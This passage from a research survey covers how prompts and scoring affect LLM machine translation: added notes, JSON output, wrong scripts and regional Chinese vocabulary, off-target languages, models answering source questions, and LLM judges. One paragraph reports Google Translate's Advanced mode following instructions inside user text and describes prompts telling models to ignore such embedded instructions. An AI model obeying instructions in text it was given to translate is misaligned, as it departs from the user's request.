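The instruction can also hide errors, which the table can't show. One of the test sentences begins "Not surprisingly, this destruction also endangers bonobo survival." Without the instruction, Qwen 2 72B first produced a German sentence that begins with *Überraschenderweise*, "surprisingly", which reverses the meaning. It then offered "a more accurate translation" with the negation restored. A user who asks for one version and no comments might get the right one, but might also get the first one with no sign of a problem. Similarly, without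 Claude's note about euros, the reader would see only a wrong price.

This mostly helps a benchmark, which has to score the model's final translation. Someone about to publish the text may prefer to read notes on uncertain passages first and delete them afterwards.

### Examples and JSON

Few-shot examples also show the model what the reply should look like, but on the evidence so far they aren't reliable on their own. The 2024 WMT prompt had three examples and the Llama and Gemma prompts had five, and the models still added text.

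They may still help in combination with an instruction. Arcan (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation*, tested three models small enough to run on a home computer. Each translated the same 1,012 English sentences into nine European languages. The plain prompt named one target language and told the model to return only the translation. A second version added five sample translations, which a program picked at random. A third asked for JSON, a format that stores each piece of text under a label so that software can find it. These are the BLEU scores for French:

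| Model | Plain prompt | Plus five random examples | JSON, no examples | JSON plus five random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 26.76 | 37.19 | 37.15 | 38.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38.46 | 41.60 | 42.47 | 42.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.53 | 36.21 | 26.01 | 30.41 |

Mistral gained more than ten points from either change. Added text is an obvious possible cause, but Arcan did not count it, and the plain prompt had already forbidden it. The scores allow a rough estimate of how much added text would explain the gap, assuming that Mistral translated equally well under both prompts and that the words it added under the plain prompt matched nothing in the reference. If those words made the output longer by a fraction $e$, every BLEU precision would be multiplied by about $1/(1+e)$. A fall from 37.19 to 26.76 would then need $e \approx 0.39$, or roughly four extra words for every ten words of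 translation.

The same assumption predicts a value for chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts single words and word pairs. It combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

With the five examples, Mistral's chrF++ score was 61.7. If precision and recall were both about 0.617, adding 39% more text would cut precision to 0.444 and leave recall unchanged, giving a score of 57.2. The actual score under the plain prompt was 58.0. The same calculation for Portuguese predicts 54.0, and the actual score was 55.7. Both predictions are slightly too low, as expected if some of the extra words matched the reference.

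Added text fits the scores well, but clumsy phrasing could also explain them. It too tends to lower BLEU more than chrF++, because BLEU depends on runs of whole words. Someone would have to read Mistral's outputs to determine the cause.

The choice of examples in the prompt made little difference. Averaged over the nine languages, five random examples raised Mistral's BLEU score by 10.3 points, and the five examples closest in meaning to the source sentence raised it by 11.0. The examples probably helped by showing what a finished reply looks like, since the similar ones should have been much better if the main benefit had been useful vocabulary. Llama 3.2 3B gained nothing from the examples, perhaps because it was already returning only the translation.

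In JSON output, the translation goes between quotation marks under the name of its language, and a program reads only that field. Notes elsewhere in the output therefore do no harm, but the program still reads any note inside the field as part of the translation. Briakou and colleagues also suggest using structured output to keep comments and alternatives separate from the translation, which would preserve warnings like the one about the price.

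The test doesn't isolate the effect of JSON, however, because the models given the JSON prompt also had to translate into French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian at once. This did not matter much for Mistral and Qwen, which returned all five translations for 1,006 and 997 of the 1,012 sentences, respectively. Llama 3.2 3B returned complete sets for 925 sentences, but for only 347 when the target languages were German, Dutch, Danish and Swedish instead.

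Missing translations therefore explain part of Llama's fall from 36.53 to 26.01. The French translations it did produce also seem to have been worse, since their average COMET score fell from 0.845 to 0.808. Arcan reports that the quality scores cover only the translations a model produced, but this is hard to reconcile with the German results. Llama's German BLEU score fell from 26.58 to 1.05 under JSON, while its COMET score fell only from 0.830 to 0.806. The BLEU calculation probably included the missing translations as empty text.

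Asking a small model for JSON can therefore produce no translation at all, where a plain request would have produced a translation with a harmless note. It is sensible to count incomplete replies before looking at any quality score. Valid formatting is also becoming a translation skill, and WMT planned to test in its 2026 task whether systems can translate a document inside JSON, HTML or CSV and return a file that still works.

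### Removing the text afterwards

Researchers can also clean up the output without changing the prompt. The simplest method is to keep only the text before the first line break. Javorský and colleagues did this in addition to using their instruction, but two of their examples show how it can fail. The Llama reply that began "Based on the provided examples" had its translation after the line break, so this method would keep the introduction and discard the translation. In the bonobo example, it would keep the mistranslation and discard the correction. The best of the more elaborate tools that Qian and Scherrer tested recovered exactly the right text only about half the time.

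In 2025, the WMT organisers dropped the examples, gave each model detailed instructions and asked it to translate a whole document (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). If the result had the wrong number of paragraphs or exceeded the length limit, they asked the model to translate the document again, one paragraph at a time. Counting paragraphs catches a note in its own paragraph, but not one at the end of a sentence.

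The texts had changed too. Kocmi and colleagues report that the organisers aimed for segments of about 100 words, so the models received fewer of the isolated fragments to which they had added comments the year before. If added text became rarer at WMT in 2025, better models may be only one of several reasons.

Vasileva tried to detect additions automatically in the output of commercial translation systems. One detector matches each word of the translation with words in the source and flags any run of two or more words that has no match. It caught all 695 translations to which the company's team had attached an opening such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:". A second detector, a neural model trained to predict translation quality, caught only 22% of them, because a fluent, friendly opening does little to lower the predicted quality.

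Additions inside the sentence were much harder to find. Human translators marked 22 of 197 English–Italian translations as containing one or a few words with no basis in the source. The word-matching detector found 17 of these but also raised 59 false alarms. The five it missed had only one extra word each, such as "breathtaking" added to the description of a balcony with "a view of the sea".

Some insertions of this kind are good translation. An Italian reader may not know what "NSW" stands for, so writing out "New South Wales" helps. Translators call this explicitation. Adding "North Korea's" to a sentence about an unnamed country's missile program is riskier, even if the guess is right. The detector can't distinguish these cases. Asking the model for only the translation is also unlikely to help, because the extra words are part of the translation.

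### Do current models still do it?

Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, including the three in Arcan's 2026 study. Vasileva's collection of small insertions dates from 2023, and the outputs from 2025 are only examples. None of the studies gives a rate for the strongest models of 2026.

There is some indirect evidence that models still add text to their translations. The University of Amsterdam's WMT 2026 prompt rules out explanations, and HardMTBench told all 22 of its systems to give only the translation. Both teams evidently thought the instruction worth including, though it may just be habit. Because they included it, their results can't show what the models would have added without it.

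Newer models may well need the instruction less. At WMT in 2024, GPT-4 added almost no text even though the prompt didn't forbid it. But the instruction is only a few words long, and in the 2025 tests it never increased the share of outputs with added text, so there is little reason to leave it out of a benchmark prompt.

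## Wrong script, wrong language or no translation at all

A request for "Chinese" doesn't specify simplified or traditional characters, and neither does an instruction to return only the translation. Traditional characters therefore count as a model error only if they keep appearing when the prompt specifies "simplified Chinese".

### Right script, wrong word

Script is the easier part of the problem because a prompt can specify it exactly, and software can convert most text that comes out in the wrong script. Converting traditional Chinese characters to simplified ones is nearly mechanical. Converting simplified to traditional is a little harder because some simplified characters have two traditional counterparts. For example, 发 becomes 發 when it means "issue" and 髮 when it means "hair".

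Conversion doesn't fix regional vocabulary, however, as these three words show:

| | "High-quality" | "Digital" | "Software" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland wording, simplified characters | 高质量 | 数字 | 软件 |
| The same words in traditional characters | 高質量 | 數字 | 軟件 |
| Usual wording in Taiwan | 高品質 | 數位 | 軟體 |

ChatGPT's traditional version of the digital economy headline mixed the last two rows. *FRMT* (2022), a test of translation into regional varieties of Portuguese and Mandarin, has a similar example. When the target was Taiwan, some translation models wrote 軟件, the mainland word in traditional script. PaLM, a much larger general model that had seen a few sample translations, wrote 軟體, the Taiwanese word. Naming Taiwan as the target was enough to get the script right in both cases, but the word depended on the model. No model matched the human translators, and the gap was especially large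 in Mandarin.

Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, measured this preference for mainland words outside translation. They listed 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, such as the computer mouse (鼠标 and 滑鼠). They gave 11 models a definition of each and asked for the word, 15 times in simplified characters and 15 times in traditional ones. They counted a term as misaligned if the model gave the other region's word at least three times.

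With simplified Chinese prompts, an average of 4.4 terms were misaligned, compared with 37.5, about a third of the list, with traditional Chinese prompts. All 11 models had more misaligned terms with traditional prompts, including two built for traditional Chinese. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the share of correct answers rose for simplified prompts but stayed about the same for traditional ones.

For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the share of answers that were simply wrong was similar in both scripts, so these models usually recognised the object and only chose the other region's name for it. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. In nine public text collections, the Taiwanese names for the misaligned terms were relatively rare, even in collections of traditional Chinese.

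However, their main prompt never mentions Taiwan. It uses traditional characters, but so does Hong Kong. One of their examples of a misaligned answer is *bōluó* (菠蘿) for pineapple, which is *fènglí* in Taiwan, but 菠蘿 is the ordinary word in Hong Kong. Some of the 37.5 terms may therefore be misaligned because the prompt didn't specify the region. Adding "as used in Taiwan" to the prompt would show how many. Terms that came out right with the addition would be prompt-fixable, and the training data would be the likelier explanation for the rest.

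Models may also understand more Taiwanese vocabulary than they produce. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RegioZH*, wrote 2,607 multiple-choice questions about regional expressions, some with several right answers, all of which the model had to select. Averaged over 11 models, from Gemma 7B to GPT-5.1, the scores were:

| Region | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 85.6% |
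| Malaysia | 54.2% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 79.5% |

Models scored slightly higher on the Taiwan questions than on the mainland ones, and converting the questions between scripts made little difference. The Hong Kong questions were hard partly because most are in written Cantonese, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. Each region had different questions, so small gaps between regions mean little. But the results weaken the explanation that models write mainland words for Taiwan because they never learned the Taiwanese ones.

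Zheng and colleagues also told five of the models to answer as an expert. The average gain ranged from 1.1 points for the mainland to 3.9 for Hong Kong. The better prompt brought out some regional knowledge, but far too little to close the gaps of 20 to 50 points between the models and human readers.

Writing the instruction in traditional characters is a poor way to request them in the answer, because the prompt's script can also change the answer's content. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that one NVIDIA model labeled the sentence "Taiwan is part of the PRC" true with probability 0.91 in simplified characters and 0.06 in traditional ones. A cleaner test keeps the instruction in one language and changes only the name of the target.

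### How benchmarks name the variety

The WMT organisers have become more specific about target languages and scripts. Two months after announcing the 2025 task, they clarified that Arabic meant Egyptian Arabic, Chinese meant simplified Chinese, and Serbian meant Serbian in Latin script (WMT, 2025). Serbian in Cyrillic was a separate target, scored only automatically.

Serbian is a simpler case than Chinese. Writers use the same words in Cyrillic and Latin, and a program can convert one alphabet to the other letter by letter. Picking the wrong alphabet is a single mistake that is easy to find and fix, although a metric that compares characters would score the translation near zero.

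The Taiwanese target that the organisers added in March 2026 requires more than the correct script. WMT deliberately kept Taiwan-specific data in the training material it recommends for that target. Its subtitle task for the same year also includes simplified Chinese into traditional Chinese for Taiwan as a translation direction, alongside English and Thai (WMT, 2026), which would make little sense if converting characters were enough.

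### Languages the model barely knows

Sometimes a model uses the wrong language even when the prompt clearly names the right one. In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová and colleagues had six models translate 500 passages from Czech into Ukrainian, using several prompts from earlier WMT systems. Every prompt named the target language, but TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for translation, tended to drift into other languages even when the prompt had no spelling mistakes.

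The researchers attribute this to TowerInstruct's weak support for Czech and Ukrainian, neither of which is on its official list of languages. A 70-billion-parameter Tower model competed in the same language pair at WMT in 2024, so more training or a larger model may well solve the problem. The official lists are only a rough guide, since Llama 3.1 doesn't list Czech or Ukrainian either, but the researchers single out only TowerInstruct for drifting under clean prompts.

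The wording mattered more for other models. The prompt "Translate the following text from [source] to [target]" worked better than the other prompts for EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5, but led Gemini 2.0 Flash to use the wrong language more often. Every model also missed the target language more often when the instruction was heavily misspelled, even though the names of the languages were spelled correctly. Errors that appear only with the misspelled version count as prompt-caused.

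Results for varieties of Chinese also depend on the model. In *SiniticMTError*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2025) tried eight small models on ten English sentences, and only three reliably produced Cantonese. For Wu, the group of varieties that includes Shanghainese, they got usable text from Qwen 2.5 Max and DeepSeek but none from Llama or NLLB-200, even after trying to improve the prompts. This is fairly good evidence against Llama, but weaker evidence against NLLB-200, because NLLB-200 is a dedicated translation system that takes a language code instead of an instruction.

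When a model answers in the wrong language or script under several clear prompts, and another model answers correctly with the same prompts, the first model is the likely cause. It may still know the language, as Merx and colleagues found with Gemma in Javanese.

Among the strongest recent models, off-target output seems to be rare. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent reports how often human evaluators found it in translations of video game text:

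| Model | Off-target outputs |
|---|---|
| Hy-MT3 30B | 0.24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.65% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.11% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.81% |

Tencent made both the test and the top-ranked model, so the order of the first few models is weak evidence. The gap between the large models and the two smaller open ones is more convincing. Even at GPT-5.5's rate, a game with 10,000 lines would have 58 faulty ones, and Tencent warns that a single faulty line can break the game.

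### Why the score may not show it

COMET can miss all of these errors. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that it doesn't penalize output in the wrong language and may give a high score to a Russian translation when the request was for Ukrainian. COMET's input doesn't include the request, and the metric builds on a multilingual network that tends to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever their language. This helps it recognise paraphrases, but probably also leads it to score a good Russian sentence much like a good Ukrainian one.

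chrF is stricter because it compares spelling. But Russian and Ukrainian share most of their letters and many word stems, so a Russian answer still earns some points. A middling chrF score could mean a poor Ukrainian translation or an excellent Russian one.

A benchmark therefore needs to check the language and script before it measures quality. To tell Russian from Ukrainian, it helps to check for ы and э, which only Russian uses, and ї and є, which only Ukrainian uses. For Chinese, a program can look for characters that exist only in the simplified set or only in the traditional one. Very short outputs may contain none, since words such as 奶茶 ("milk tea") are written the same way in both.

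The check also has to cover the whole output. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) describes a model that translated a classical text into English and then continued in modern Chinese. A program that detects only the main language might miss this.

Script checks can't identify a regional variety. Text in traditional characters could be Cantonese or Taiwanese Mandarin, so Liu and colleagues also looked for characters specific to Cantonese. A benchmark needs a list of regional terms to catch 軟件 in a text for Taiwan, and it will miss any word not on the list.

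*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that software detects from those it misses. In one test, the model TAIDE wrote the railway station names "banqiao" and "zuoying" in Latin letters when the task required the Chinese names. A program can reject such an answer and request another. A wrong but valid date passes the same check, as would a mainland word in traditional characters.

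### When the model answers the text

In the financial news study, ERNIE-Bot answered the headline on China's industrial heartland and returned another in Chinese. Both headlines were questions. A chat model receives the instruction and the passage as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. If the passage is a question, the prompt ends with a question, and the model has been trained to answer questions.

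*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models translate a question or answer it, using factual questions as the source text. Some came with an extra line telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. In some model families, larger models did worse when given no sample translations, possibly because larger models usually know more answers and follow instructions better. Results were also much worse when the prompt was in English. If changing the language of the instruction restores the translation, the error is prompt-fixable, even though the tendency to answer comes from the model's training.

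The same thing can happen in a product that shows its users no prompt. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that Google Translate's new Advanced mode sometimes followed instructions in the text, while the older Classic mode didn't. Users can't rewrite any instruction that Google places around their text, so they can only switch modes. Google could test whether a different instruction prevents the problem.

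Researchers who translate questions and commands often try to prevent the model from answering or obeying them instead of translating. The prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) puts the source between tags and tells the model to treat it as plain text and ignore any instructions inside it. The prompt in *MDER-DR* (2026) tells the model not to answer the question, then repeats this in capital letters. Both teams evidently expected the problem, but their prompts don't show how often it occurred or whether the warnings helped.

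There seems to be little direct evidence on whether marking off the source text works. The closest evidence comes from Schmidtová and colleagues, who tested a prompt with "###" headings for the instruction, the input and the response. It helped OpenAI's model, but the others tended to copy parts of the prompt into their output. The passages were ordinary WMT texts and the prompts also differed in other ways, so the result is better evidence of the side effects of headings than of how they affect the translation of questions.

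A direct test would need only a few hundred headlines that are questions, each translated several times with the same instruction, with and without tags around the headline. If the model stops answering the headlines when they are tagged, the missing boundary was the cause. If it still answers them, rewriting the headlines as statements would show whether the question form triggers the answers. A model that translates "China's industrial heartland can revive" but answers the question version even with tags has a problem that tags don't fix.

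### Text that comes back untranslated

Copying is harder to judge than answering because it is sometimes correct. Web addresses and usernames should stay as they are, but *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* reports that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gave no translation at all for a username or hashtag on its own. In a scientific reference, the newer Tencent model kept the authors' names and the journal in Latin letters and translated only the title, as Chinese readers would expect. The older one translated nearly everything, including the journal name *Biomolecules* (《生物分子》), which would make the article harder to find.

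A whole sentence left in the source language is usually a fault, and training can cause it. *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (2024) reports that its translation models left some sentences untranslated, with no clear pattern, when they were used to translate instructions for chatbots. Early tests had suggested that the models struggled with inputs of several sentences, so the researchers joined half of the training sentences into chunks of two to six, and the output became more consistent. This suggests that the fault lay in the model, although a user might also have avoided it without retraining by translating one sentence at a time.

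Models can also continue a text that breaks off. *Hy-MT3* reports that 9.8% of the new model's translations had instruction-following problems, down from 16.5% for its predecessor on the same 5,000 texts. Tencent says the improvement came mainly from the model no longer completing or extending the source, and from better handling of formats and tags. Since the task was the same, at least part of the problem came from the earlier model. A line in the prompt saying that the text may be incomplete might also have helped the earlier model, but the comparison doesn't test that.

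It isn't always clear what counts as completing a text. One of Tencent's examples is a Chinese sentence about promoting culture that stops before its last verb. The old model added "integrate" and the new one added "linking". English needs a verb there, so a human translator would probably have added one too.

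## How much of the difference between prompts is a difference in translation

A model may score higher under one prompt than under another because it translated better, or because it put less text around the same translation. Let $S(p)$ be the average score of the full output under prompt $p$, and $T(p)$ the score of the translation alone, after someone has deleted everything else. The gap between two prompts then has two parts:

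$$S(p_1)-S(p_2)=\big[T(p_1)-T(p_2)\big]+\big[(S(p_1)-T(p_1))-(S(p_2)-T(p_2))\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference in translation, and the second is the effect of added text, which can be large. In the digital economy headline, a second script and two labels lowered ChatGPT's score by 23 BLEU points.

### Four prompts with mistakes in them

In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová and colleagues asked whether people who write imperfect English get worse translations. They took four prompts from systems entered at WMT in 2024 and added a minimal one for comparison:

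| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Translate Input from [source] to [target]", with "###" headings for the instruction, the input and the response |
| 2 | Asks for a translation of "the following line", tells the model to "be very literal" and forbids explanations |
| 3 | "Translate this from [source] to [target]", then the passage after the name of its language, then the name of the target language and a colon |
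| 4 | "Translate the following text from [source] to [target]", then the passage |
| Minimal | Prompt 3 without its first line |

Six models translated 500 passages in each of three language pairs: Czech to Ukrainian, English to German and English to Chinese. Two were commercial (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, EuroLLM and TowerInstruct). The researchers scored the outputs with COMET and chrF.

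They then introduced seven kinds of error into the four WMT prompts but left the passage and the language names unchanged. A program misspelled words the way learners and native speakers do, in up to 40% of the characters. A language model imitated people who spell English by ear, learners with a small vocabulary, and people who type casually. Two other kinds combined misspelling with either learner phrasing or casual wording. As a control, the program scrambled letters at random.

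The researchers used a neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers to measure how close each damaged prompt's meaning was to the original's. They then correlated this similarity with translation quality. A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as prompts became less similar to the original, and a negative correlation means that quality tended to rise.

| Kind of error | Example | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | All |
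|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | "Reaajaky fgo trormm" | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Spelling by ear | "Translejt de follouing lajn" | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Casual and misspelled | | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Misspelling | "Tranzlate dhiss" | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Learner phrasing, misspelled | | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
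| Casual wording | "German version of this pls" | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.31 | −0.17 | 0.44 |
| Learner phrasing | "Make this text in German" | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.67 | 0.18 |

Spelling mattered more than phrasing, with overall correlations of 0.49 for spelling and 0.18 for phrasing. On Prompt 3, ordinary misspelling had no consistent effect. The researchers attribute this to the prompt's length, since most of it is the language names and the passage, which both survived the misspelling. On Prompt 4, scores were higher with simpler phrasing, perhaps because the original wording was weak.

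These correlations measure how regular the decline was, not how steep. Even a fall in COMET from 0.80 to 0.79 would give a perfect correlation if it followed a straight line. Schmidtová and colleagues nevertheless sometimes read the figures as the damage per unit of error. They also grouped the prompts into bands of similar damage before correlating, so each figure may summarise only a few points, and the −0.67 is probably less remarkable than it looks.

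The first main finding, which doesn't depend on the correlations, is that the choice among the four prompts affected translation quality more than most realistic errors in the prompts did. A good prompt with a few mistakes could produce better translations than a weaker prompt with none. The minimal prompt did reasonably well, but not as well as the best one.

However, the four WMT prompts don't all contain the same instructions. Prompt 2 specifies a very literal translation, so its output should be worded differently, and it is the only one that forbids explanations. Fu and colleagues' four prompts were close to paraphrases, and their BLEU scores hardly varied. The larger gaps between the WMT prompts may therefore come partly from their different instructions.

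### What lay behind the low scores

The second main finding is that each model's translations stayed fairly stable whatever the errors in the prompt. The researchers found this by reading a sample of the lowest-scoring translations in each setting, and every translation of ten passages per language pair. When a score fell, it was usually because the model had added extra text: the name of the target language, a line such as "here is your translation", the source sentence again, or a paraphrase of the prompt. Damaged prompts also made the outputs longer on average, though the length of Qwen's outputs hardly changed.

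Gemini wrote the longest outputs. With both clean and damaged prompts, it often gave several versions of a translation or wrote out the Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters. Fu and colleagues saw ChatGPT do the same with headlines, but Gemini's behavior wasn't limited to headlines. The researchers don't break this behavior down by prompt, so it isn't clear whether Prompt 2's ban on explanations reduced it. Gemini also explained its choice of words more often as the errors in the prompt increased, perhaps because a badly spelled request looks like one from a language learner.

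GPT-4o-mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, was the exception. It added little text, and its translations varied more from one prompt to the next. A lower score for this model was therefore more likely to mean a worse translation, at least until random letters made the prompt unreadable. Some of the variation may be chance, because Schmidtová and colleagues don't report repeated runs with an unchanged prompt. But the pattern makes sense, because if a model adds nothing, the second bracket in the formula is close to zero and any difference in score comes from the translation. If newer models also add less text, GPT-4o-mini may be a better guide to them than the other five models are.

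The reading is limited evidence. A long note lowers a score far more than a clumsy phrase does, so a sample of the lowest-scoring outputs will contain many notes even if clumsy phrases are more common. The sample of ten passages per language pair avoids this problem, but it is small and the researchers give no counts. They have published all the outputs, so anyone could delete the added text, rescore the translations and calculate both brackets.

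When more than about half of the characters were scrambled, only the language names and the passage in the prompt were still legible, yet the models often produced valid translations, even at error rates of 70% and above. EuroLLM repeated the garbled instruction and then wrote a fluent German sentence. GPT-4o-mini commented on the typos, repeated the English, translated it and offered more help. Llama treated the instruction as a cipher and "decoded" it as "Fantastical life line gone". The first two outputs would score much lower on an automatic metric, although a reader could easily find a good translation in each.

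This is probably because the training data contains many passages in which the same sentence appears in two languages, each labelled with the language's name, so the names and the sentence are enough to suggest the task. Schmidtová and colleagues infer that if a handful of prompts can't get a model to do a task, more work on the prompt probably won't either. That is plausible for the basic ability to translate between two languages, but less so for script or register, which a language name and a sentence don't indicate.

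### One prompt for every model

No prompt was best for all six models, and the best prompt for one could be the worst for another. The "###" headings in Prompt 1 suited only GPT-4o-mini, so a benchmark that used only that prompt would have made GPT-4o-mini look better relative to the other models than the translations justified. A benchmark that used only Prompt 4 would have favored EuroLLM and Qwen over Gemini.

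A model tuned for translation can be even more sensitive to the prompt's format. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a study of translating scientific texts for African languages, reports that TranslateGemma-12B scored 32.9 on chrF with a plain prompt and 12.2 with a fixed template and ten sample translations. With the plain prompt, it was the best open system on whole documents. The researchers attribute the low score to a mismatch with the format, not an inability to translate. The model would have looked incapable if tested only with the template, which is a reason to try more than a few prompts before giving up on a model.

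In the same study, whether the template seemed to help depended on the metric. For three open models, it raised COMET considerably but lowered chrF by 6 to 24 points, because the models produced fluent text that wasn't a faithful translation. For two other models, it raised COMET by 5 to 10 points without this drop in chrF. Increasing the number of examples from five to ten with the same template changed COMET by at most 1.5 points, so the gain came from the template.

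COMET can also hide the damage when a prompt makes a model return nothing. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) found that the metric gives empty outputs a positive score. For most language directions, about 0.25% of empty lines scored higher than a real system's translation of the same sentence. With one version of COMET, the figure for German to English was 1.45%. The researchers recommend scoring every empty output as zero before averaging.

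Researchers have chosen prompts in different ways. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) reports that a prompt from earlier work didn't reliably produce clean output. The researchers wrote two more and kept the one that most consistently gave only the translation; their stated reason was to keep COMET and BLEU comparisons valid. *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) describes separate prompts, with five sample translations for models without chat tuning and an instruction to give only the translation for chat models. Separate prompts let each model work in a familiar format, but part of the gap between two models may then come from the prompts. A shared prompt avoids that but may handicap a model that handles it badly.

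### Twelve ways to ask the same question

Outside translation, there is stronger evidence that scoring can make models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, each with 12 prompt templates. For the three multiple-choice sets, the templates differed in how they introduced the question, whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and how they asked for the answer.

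Evaluators often score multiple-choice questions by log-likelihood. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and take the most probable option as its answer, ignoring the text the model would write. This can go wrong when the template asks for a whole sentence, such as "I have chosen option B". The most probable next word is then "I", and the probabilities of the options may be a poor guide to which one the model would choose.

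Hua and colleagues compared log-likelihood scoring with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read the model's written reply and decided whether it matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B under log-likelihood scoring ranged across the 12 templates from 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, accuracy averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the model answered about nine in ten questions correctly even with the template that had scored 0.25.

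The rankings became more stable too. The researchers measured agreement between the rankings under two templates with Spearman's coefficient,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\,(d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_K^2)}{K^3-K}$$

in which $K$ stands for the number of models and each $d$ for the number of places that one model moves between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 on average if the orders are unrelated. With four models, swapping two neighbors gives 0.8. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average over all pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. An average of 0.92 is what would result if 60% of the pairs gave identical rankings and 40% differed by one such swap.

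The table gives the results for all six sets. The fourth column shows agreement between the judge and human annotators beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows how often the annotators found one model either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

| Question set | Rank agreement, fixed scoring | Rank agreement, judge | Judge and humans | Same result under all 12 |
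|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 0.98 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the four open models, the NarrativeQA row compares four models, and the last two rows compare all seven. Results for two older models, Llama 2 and an early Mistral, also became much steadier under the judge, so better models alone don't explain the effect.

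On MATH, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave rankings as stable as those from the language-model judge. Stability seems to depend on whether the scorer can recognise the same answer in a different form.

The last column shows that prompts can change individual results even when they hardly change the average. For 48% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, whether Gemma 2 answered correctly depended on which of the 12 templates was used. The average stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A test for prompt-fixable errors looks at one error at a time, so it would have to account for these changes even when the overall score doesn't move. The judge's rankings on this set also agreed only moderately, at 0.50, probably because four small models score close together on questions this hard.

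### Judging without an answer key

Hua and colleagues made the judge's task easy by giving it the correct answer and telling it to ignore any explanation in the reply. Evaluating a translation is harder because a text has many correct translations, and the evaluator also has to decide whether to ignore an explanation.

The task in their study closest to translation is NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words. Its fixed scoring counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". BLEU has the same weakness. Using the judge made the rankings more stable, but the judge agreed with people less than it did on the other datasets. The annotators also agreed less with one another, at 0.69, so the judge was about as reliable on this task as another person.

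Translations can be judged usefully even when there is no single right answer. Merx and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rate translations into five languages, and its ratings correlated with those of native speakers at 0.73 or higher in every language. The correlations for COMET and chrF++ were between 0.27 and 0.62. Showing Gemini a reference translation made little difference.

But the judge is a prompted model too, and its prompt can affect the result. Schmidtová and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, with two prompts that ask for a score from 0 to 100. With the error-free version of one prompt, the scores for individual passages had a correlation of only 0.16 with human scores. The researchers counted any reply that wasn't a properly formatted score as zero, and they suspect that this rule contributed to the poor result. Unlike the other prompt, this one doesn't forbid extra text.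 If the judge added comments to its scores, the problem of added text also affected the scoring.

More recent judges still depend on their instructions. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had GPT-5.2 mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations under eight sets of instructions and compared the marks with those of professional linguists. The F1 score, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of marks that were right, ranged from 27.0 to 39.3, compared with 45.5 for agreement between the linguists. The best set combined detailed definitions with short examples of errors. Without the examples, it did worse than a much shorter set.

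The judge's results varied less when it picked the better of two translations. It agreed with the experts on 55% to 63% of 300 pairs, and with so few pairs, gaps of a few points could be chance. With the instructions that were best for finding errors, it agreed on only 57%. It may therefore be safer to compare two translation prompts by having a judge pick the better output than by counting the errors under each. Judges are also improving, and a combination of three models reached an F1 of 52.1, which is higher than the agreement between experts.

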